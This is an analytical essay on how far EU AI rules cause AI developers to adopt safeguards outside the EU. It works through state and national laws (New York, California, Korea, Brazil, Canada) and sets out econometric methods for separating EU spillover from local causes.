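New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. It also requires large developers to have a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CSIS found that the final text had moved closer to SB 53. New York adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, added loss of control to the risks the law covers, and dropped a requirement for outside evaluation.

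The most immediate source of these changes is California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom, in signing it, presented it as a blueprint for other states. An analyst should therefore avoid counting California and New York as two independent local decisions. Other states that copied California's 15-day deadline would be repeating either a single borrowing from the EU or a single Californian choice, depending on where California got the number.

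### When two laws each require the same framework

Since January 2026, a large developer that sells in both California and the EU has had two legal reasons to keep a safety framework. OpenAI, for example, published a framework in May 2026 to serve both sets of rules. It would have published one without the EU rules, because SB 53 requires it, and probably would have done so without SB 53, because it had signed the Code. An analyst who judges each law separately could therefore wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

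The mistake is to remove one law and leave the other in place. A tenant whose landlord and insurer both insist on a smoke alarm would keep it if either of them dropped the rule, but perhaps not if both did. For a developer, there are four possible situations:

| | With SB 53 | Without SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| With EU rules | Framework | Framework |
| Without EU rules | Framework | Depends on the company |

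An analyst who asks whether a framework would exist without one of the laws is comparing the top-left cell with one of its neighbours, and finds no change. To measure the laws' combined effect, the analyst has to compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which had frameworks in 2023, the bottom-right cell probably contains a framework too, though perhaps a weaker one. Anthropic raised this risk in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, warning that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. For a company that started late, the bottom-right cell may contain no framework.

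The analyst can still separate the two laws' effects where their requirements differ. A framework published in full suggests the influence of California's law, while a section on harmful manipulation suggests that of the EU's.

Model size can also help separate EU influence from local choice. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the threshold in California's SB 53 and about fifteen between that threshold and the EU's lower one. The estimates probably miss some large models, since Anthropic has published a compliance document for SB 53 but has no models in the top group. But if a developer's models all actually fall between the two thresholds, it is subject to EU rules and not to SB 53, so its framework would be much better evidence of EU influence than one from OpenAI.

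For a short period, from August to December 2025, the EU duties applied and SB 53 did not, and xAI finished its framework in that time. A longer test may come if SB 53 is struck down or overridden. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it wants Congress to override them. If developers kept publishing full frameworks without SB 53, that would show they had not needed California's law to do so, whereas cutting them down to the summaries in the Code would show that SB 53 had been getting developers to publish more than EU rules did.

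### South Korea, Brazil and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. According to CEPA, it uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but has no outright bans and no heavy inspection before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials mostly step in after a system is on the market, and fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €30 million, roughly 1,400 times as much.

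The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that Korea's law derives from the AI Act, because words like "risk" and "transparency" were common in international documents on AI well before 2024. The idea of singling out sensitive uses may owe more to the EU's high-risk category. Even so, Korea's duties for these systems began almost two years before the EU's are due to start. If a Korean bank began checking its credit-scoring software in early 2026, Korean law was already binding and the EU's high-risk duties were not. Korea's fines are small, so the law alone may not change what a large foreign developer does.

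Brazil's bill is closer to the AI Act, with separate rules for excessive, high and lower risks. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and it was still pending in the lower house in August 2025. When legislators cite the EU as a model, analysts should check the bill's text. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the legislator in charge of an earlier lower-house bill in Brazil named the EU as its main inspiration, yet that bill left AI to existing sector regulators and created no new rules specific to AI.

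Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends unfinished bills. CEPA counts it among the few measures that closely resemble the AI Act. As proposals, neither bill has bound any company. At most, some companies may have prepared for them, which would be hard to distinguish from preparing for the AI Act.

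### How many countries have copied the AI Act?

CEPA finds few copies of the AI Act. It names Peru, which has passed AI laws that resemble the EU's, along with the Brazilian and Canadian bills, and lists the UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia and others as taking a lighter approach. CEPA looks for countries that adopt the EU's actual duties, especially the costly checks before a product goes on sale, rather than just its vocabulary.

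ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* describes much stronger EU influence. ITIF, a think tank that opposes this kind of regulation, calls it "regulatory imperialism" and lists 21 countries that had adopted or proposed EU-style digital rules by August 2025. But the list combines the AI Act with the GDPR, the DMA and the EU's law on online platforms, and counts proposals the same as laws in force. For the AI Act, the paper's text names only Brazil, Peru and Turkey, where the law is still a draft. ITIF adds that India and South Africa decided against copying the Act.

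The two organisations nearly agree on AI, since each names three countries and two of the three are the same. They differ over how much can be inferred about the AI Act from the GDPR's success. Crum accepts that the GDPR inspired a Californian privacy law in 2018 and a Brazilian one in 2020, so ITIF is right that EU rules can influence laws elsewhere. But much of ITIF's case that the EU coerces other countries depends on adequacy decisions, which the AI Act lacks. ITIF also points to countries' dependence on trade with the EU, but South Africa chose a different approach to AI even though, by ITIF's figures, the EU accounts for 40 percent of its e-commerce trade.

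Some apparent copies of the AI Act need separate treatment. Peru passed its main AI law in July 2023, before the EU had agreed its own, so it could have drawn only on drafts. CEPA also reports doubts about whether Peru can enforce its law. Norway is bringing the AI Act into national law because it belongs to the European Economic Area, so this is closer to direct legal reach than to imitation. Switzerland has chosen to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is European but is not EU law.

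CEPA's narrower test is more useful for comparing safeguards, because borrowed language in a national strategy does not make any company test a model. ITIF's wider count is better for spotting laws that might matter in a few years. If Turkey passed its draft law, for example, an analyst studying Turkish safeguards would need to know that its drafters had paid particular attention to the AI Act.

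## Estimating how much of the adoption outside the EU is due to EU rules

A trace of EU law in a company's policy or a state's statute shows that the EU had some influence, but not how much. To estimate that influence, an analyst has to compare the number of developers that use a safeguard outside the EU with the number that would use it there without the EU rule. Nobody can observe the second number, so most of the work is finding a good substitute for it.

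### The gap between markets

In an invented example, 100 developers each sell AI systems both in the EU and elsewhere. The EU begins to require a safeguard. Two years later, 90 of the developers apply it to users in the EU, and 75 apply it to users elsewhere. Suppose the analyst knows that 40 would have applied it in both places without the rule.

| | With the EU rule | Without the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
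| Adoption in the EU | *E₁* = 90% | *E₀* = 40% |
| Adoption elsewhere | *W₁* = 75% | *W₀* = 40% |

The rule's true effect in the EU is *E₁ − E₀*, or 50 percentage points. The spillover is *W₁ − W₀*, or 35 points. An analyst who simply compares the two markets sees only the naive gap, *E₁ − W₁*, which is 15 points. Adding and subtracting the two baselines shows how these figures fit together:

*E₁ − W₁ = (E₁ − E₀) − (W₁ − W₀) + (E₀ − W₀)*

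If the baselines are equal, the last bracket is zero, which leaves:

*naive gap = true effect in the EU − spillover elsewhere*

*15 = 50 − 35*

The gap shrinks as a rule spreads further. In the example, EU rules account for 35 of the 75 adopting developers outside the EU, or about 47 percent. An analyst who credited all 75 to local laws, campaigns and the developers themselves would overstate the contribution of these other causes by 35 developers.

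Baselines are not always equal. If European customers had already been asking for the safeguard, 50 developers might have applied it in the EU without the rule and only 40 elsewhere. The gap would still be 15 points, but the rule's true effect in the EU would be 40 points. The gap equals that effect minus the rule's 35-point effect elsewhere, plus the 10-point difference in baselines (15 = 40 − 35 + 10).

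Comparing changes over time solves part of this problem. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts each market's starting level, so the levels don't have to match as long as both markets would have changed by the same amount without the rule. But *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) proves that the estimate equals the total effect minus the average spillover onto the comparison group.

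Spillover can also make a rule's effect look larger than it is. If developers moved their safety staff to European compliance and neglected other markets, adoption elsewhere might fall to 30 percent. The gap between the EU and other markets would then be 60 points, more than the true effect of 50.

The GDPR figures give an idea of how large the error can be. If Peukert and colleagues had used websites beyond the law's reach as an unaffected control group, they would have subtracted the 2.2 percent cut in outside domains on those websites from the 7.6 percent cut on EU websites with EU audiences, and put the GDPR's effect at about 5.4 percent. If the GDPR caused both reductions, that estimate would have missed more than a quarter of its effect.

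A direct comparison of markets assumes no interference, meaning that the treatment one unit receives does not affect another unit's outcome. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a guide to estimating causal effects when this assumption fails, traces the idea to Cox (1958) and connects it with Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption". Here the units are markets and the treatment is the EU rule. A developer that sells both in the EU and elsewhere can violate the assumption by following the EU rule in its other markets too.

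*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes two errors that result from wrongly assuming no interference. The analyst misses the spillover, which is part of the policy's effect, and also misestimates the effect on the treated units. Surveying 10,000 developers would measure the 15-point gap more precisely, but the gap would still be a wrong estimate of the effect of the EU rules.

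### Recovering the missing baseline

In practice the analyst has to estimate the 40 percent, usually from companies that the rule could not have reached. Butts illustrates the value of an unaffected comparison group with two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that gave businesses incentives to move into poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also helped the areas next to them.

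Butts shows that comparing treated units only with units the spillover doesn't reach recovers the total effect. The analyst needs to know which units those are, but not how the spillover travels. The method works with economic distance, such as links in a supply chain, as well as geographic distance, and for AI safeguards the natural measure is exposure to the EU.

Suppose the analyst finds 50 other developers with no EU exposure, and 20 of them, or 40 percent, use the safeguard. This would give the same baseline as before, but these developers may differ from the original 100 in ways that affect adoption.

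The unexposed developers are probably smaller, with less money for safeguards. The analyst could estimate how much this matters by looking at a safeguard that no law requires. If 60 percent of the exposed developers use it and 45 percent of the unexposed ones do, size and resources might account for 15 points. In that case, 55 percent of the exposed developers would have adopted the EU-required safeguard without the EU rules, and the estimated spillover falls to 20 points.

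The unexposed developers may also follow norms set by the market leaders. Suppose 5 of the 20 that adopted the safeguard did so only because the leaders had, and the leaders had adopted it because of the EU rule. Without the rule, 15 of the 50 would have adopted it, so the baseline falls to 30 percent and the spillover rises to 45 percentage points.

| Assumption about developers without EU exposure | Baseline | True effect in the EU | Spillover elsewhere | EU's share of adoption elsewhere |
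|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are a good substitute | 40% | 50 points | 35 points | 47% |
| They are smaller and adopt less | 55% | 35 points | 20 points | 27% |
| Some of them copied the leaders | 30% | 60 points | 45 points | 60% |
| They are smaller, and some copied | 45% | 45 points | 30 points | 40% |

The naive gap is 15 points in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. Without a good reason to prefer one row, the analyst can say only that EU rules account for 20 to 45 of the 75 points, or roughly a quarter to three-fifths of adoption outside the EU. This range reflects uncertainty about whether the unexposed developers are a fair comparison, not sampling error, so finding 500 more like them would not narrow it.

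Records from before the EU rule was proposed can help set an upper limit on the spillover. If 25 of the 100 exposed developers already had the safeguard then, and would have kept it without the rule, the baseline is at least 25 percent and the spillover is at most 50 percentage points. Some might not have kept it, because companies sometimes abandon voluntary commitments.

Another way to estimate the baseline is to forecast it from the trend before the rule. This suits safeguards with a long history, but AI companies published their first safety frameworks only in September 2023, when they already knew that the EU meant to regulate them.

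### Testing dates and wording

Six tests can help an analyst decide where in the range the answer probably lies. The simplest is to compare dates. A company can't have adopted a safeguard because of a rule it had no reason to expect, so if the safeguard was in place before the EU proposed anything, that is strong evidence against EU influence. Adoption shortly after an EU deadline is weaker evidence for EU influence, because something else at the time may have caused it.

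The GDPR could have affected any of the websites Frankenreiter studied, so he had no control group and instead compared the weeks around its start with other periods. Between April and July 2018, half of the 357 American websites added at least 10 percent new text to their privacy policies, compared with 5.6 percent between November 2017 and February 2018. Another cause could explain this increase only if it took effect in the same few weeks.

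With AI, other causes of adoption often arise around the same time as an EU deadline. The EU's and California's labelling duties began on the same day, and a company that revises its policy every five weeks will have a new version close to any deadline.

When dates can't show whether a company was following EU rules, an analyst can help settle the question by checking its policy for phrases that are rare outside those rules. A policy that covers the same subject without any of these phrases is evidence against EU influence, as is one that uses another law's terms, like OpenAI's Californian training-data summary.

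Frankenreiter tested wording with software that groups words that tend to occur together. GDPR-related vocabulary made up less than 3 percent of the average American policy before the law took effect and more than 7 percent by July 2018. Some overall increase was almost guaranteed, because he defined that vocabulary as the groups of words whose use had at least doubled when the law took effect. The differences between websites are more informative. In 152 of the 357 policies, this vocabulary still made up less than half a percent of the text in July.

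The most common error with the wording test is counting new text as a new protection. Frankenreiter's software could not detect when a website gave new rights only to Europeans, and an AI developer can use the Code's terms to describe a test it was already running.

### Testing exposure and placebos

If EU rules caused a safeguard to spread, developers with more to lose in the EU should apply it outside the EU more often. In the invented example, adoption outside the EU might be 85 percent among the 50 developers with the highest EU sales and 65 percent among the other 50, which would support EU influence. A rate of 75 percent in both groups would count against it, unless even the developers with lower EU sales had so much at stake that higher sales made no difference.

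Company size often confounds this test. Developers with high EU sales tend to be large, so they also have more safety staff, get more attention from journalists and are more likely to fall under California's SB 53. The analyst should therefore compare companies of similar total size. Frankenreiter accounted for size, but only among the 70 websites that had already strengthened their policies, so his results do little to explain why they did so.

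Exposure can also depend on what a rule targets. Peukert and colleagues studied companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. After the GDPR took effect, suppliers that had earlier disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6 percent of the websites using them, relative to other suppliers. A general move away from outside suppliers would have affected both groups. An analyst could similarly compare an AI developer's models just above and just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the developer evaluates them equally thoroughly, the threshold probably doesn't prompt the evaluations.

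A placebo test looks for an effect where EU law should not have one. The analyst chooses a safeguard that EU law has never required, such as a promise to keep retired models available to researchers, but that might spread for the same non-EU reasons as a required one. Suppose that use of this safeguard outside the EU rose by 30 points while use of the required one rose by 35. A general increase in safety work would then explain most of the rise in the required safeguard, leaving only about 5 points for EU rules. If use of the placebo hardly changed, EU rules would be a much better explanation.

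The test fails if the EU rule affects the placebo too. A developer that hires a safety team to comply with the Code may also give that team work the Code doesn't mention. Adoption of the placebo then rises partly because of the EU, and the analyst underestimates the EU's influence. Publishing a full safety framework would therefore be a bad placebo, because the Code calls for at most a summary but the same staff write both documents. California also requires the full version. The analyst should choose the placebo before seeing the results, because with enough candidates it is easy to find one that gives the desired answer.

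### Testing delayed duties and EU-only switches

If the EU postpones a duty and a company then slows its work outside Europe, the company was probably responding to the EU deadline. If the company keeps the same pace, that is evidence against EU influence.

The AI Omnibus allows two tests of this kind, because it postponed the duties for high-risk systems and gave older generative systems until December 2026 to mark their output. In September, the rules could therefore have required a company to mark the output of a new image generator but not that of an old one. If the company started marking the old generator's output worldwide only in late November, the EU deadline would be a good explanation. If it was already marking the output of both in August, that would suggest another reason, perhaps California's law or the convenience of a single system.

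A company's decision to keep a safeguard is weak evidence of why it built the safeguard if the work was already finished. Less than three months before the original deadline, negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules, and many companies may have been almost ready by then. Keeping a finished safeguard may cost them almost nothing, whatever their reason for building it. The test works better for safeguards with continuing costs, such as paying staff to review automated decisions.

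Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus gave companies a broader legal basis under the GDPR for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A maker of hiring software might therefore have continued its bias tests in Europe because they had become legally easier. Its practices for American customers would be better evidence of how much its testing depended on EU rules.

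The last test is to look for a switch that turns a safeguard on only for users in the EU. Finding one is the most direct evidence against spillover, because the company had the safeguard ready and chose not to extend it. Frankenreiter compared the American and European privacy policies of 67 services that had both, so differences between companies could not explain the result. In 33 of them, the European policy gained at least five percentage points more new text than the American one. If a company has such switches for other features but applies a safeguard everywhere, technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation for that choice. The company may be extending the EU rule voluntarily or responding to something local.

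Analysts go wrong when they apply evidence about one layer of a product to another. Delayed and withheld releases, for example, do not show that companies can train a separate model for Europeans. Such cases are also becoming rarer, and *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests this may be because companies' compliance teams have matured or regulators have made the rules clearer.

### Why frontier developers are hard to compare

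An analyst studying the most capable models will have fewer than 100 developers to compare. With a dozen, one company's decision changes the adoption rate by about 8 points. The baseline is even less certain. If two of five comparable developers without EU exposure use the safeguard, the baseline is 40 percent. One adopter more or fewer would make it 60 or 20 percent, so the spillover in the example could range from 15 to 55 points. With so few companies, it is better to judge each one separately and report a count than to calculate a percentage.

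Developers also tend to sell one model worldwide. If 90 of the 100 developers built a safeguard into their only model, adoption would be 90 percent both in the EU and elsewhere. The gap between the markets would be zero, although the true effect in the EU and the spillover elsewhere would each be 50 points. For this kind of safeguard, the analyst can't measure the rule's effect by comparing markets and has to rely on dates, exposure and the other tests.

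The baseline will be too high if developers adopt the safeguard early because they expect the rule. Butts's formula is valid only if nobody changes their behaviour before the treatment begins, but AI developers could read drafts of the Act and the Code. If 15 of the 100 developers adopted early for this reason, a survey just before the deadline would find 55 adopters instead of 40. The analyst would then estimate the spillover at 20 points instead of 35 and wrongly conclude that the early adopters had acted independently of the rule. Using an earlier starting date avoids this but leaves more time for other causes to affect adoption.

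The most serious problem is that no frontier developer, including those in China, is clearly free of EU exposure. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, but a company that offers a model in the EU without a required summary is still subject to the rule and may be breaking it. Its behaviour reflects how well the EU enforces the rule, so it can't be used to infer what companies would do without one. Chinese developers also have to follow Chinese law, which makes them a poor guide to what American developers would have done.

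Statistical methods cannot fully make up for the missing group. Synthetic control, a popular method, compares the affected unit with a weighted average of other units. According to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), spillover can bias this method much more than difference-in-differences if it affects the units with the most weight. That is likely here, because the best matches for OpenAI would be companies such as Anthropic and Google, which face the same EU rules. The paper offers a correction that can often work even if the rule has affected every unit, but it then requires more assumptions about how the spillover works. Synthetic control also relies on many observations from before the rule, and frontier AI has few.

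### Grading the evidence and sharing the credit

For these reasons, the evidence on real AI safeguards supports rough grades better than exact percentages. In the table below, the EU's share is the part of adoption outside the EU that probably would not exist without EU rules, whether it is a by-product of the rules' direct legal reach or a voluntary extension. "Low" means under a quarter, "medium" a quarter to three-quarters, and "high" over three-quarters. The grades are judgements based on the earlier checks, not results of the formula.

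| Safeguard outside the EU | EU's share | Confidence | Main reason | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks at developers that had one by 2023 | Low | High | They came before any EU duty | Evidence that a developer kept its framework only because of EU rules |
| Safety frameworks at later adopters | Low to medium | Low | The Seoul commitments and SB 53 are strong alternative explanations | New frameworks from developers covered by EU rules but not SB 53 |
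| Parts of frameworks that closely match the Code | Medium to high | Moderate | They share unusual details with the Code | Evidence that developers suggested those details to the drafters |
| Training-data summaries on the EU template | High | High | Most appeared around the time the Commission gained the power to fine | Evidence that developers had planned to publish them anyway |
| Public information about training data in general | Low to medium | Moderate | Major developers published Californian disclosures first | Important details found only in the EU summaries |
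| Watermarks in Claude's text | High | Fairly high | Anthropic says it added them to comply with the AI Act | Worldwide marking that continues after Anthropic can limit it by region |
| Marks on images from large providers | Low | Moderate | Google started in 2023, and California has a similar law | Evidence that other large providers started only because of the EU |

A high share does not mean that people outside Europe gain much, since most of the summaries on the EU template are vague.

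Credit is harder to divide when either of two laws would have been enough to cause adoption. In the example, 40 developers would apply the safeguard elsewhere without the EU rule. Suppose 25 of them adopted it before any law required it, and the other 15 would apply it because of a local law, though the EU rule alone would also have been enough for them. Removing only the EU rule would reduce the number of adopters by 35, but removing both laws would reduce it by 50. The 15 are attributable to the two laws jointly, so an analyst should report them separately instead of assigning them to either law.

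A report on the example could read: "Of the 75 developers that apply this safeguard outside the EU, about 35 (plausible range 20 to 45) probably would not do so without the EU rule. About 25 adopted it before any law. For the remaining 15 or so, either the EU rule or a local law alone would have been enough."

For a single company, the sentence can give causes instead of numbers: "OpenAI had a safety framework before California or the EU called for one. Both now call for one, and some details of the framework's 2026 version seem to come from the EU's Code."
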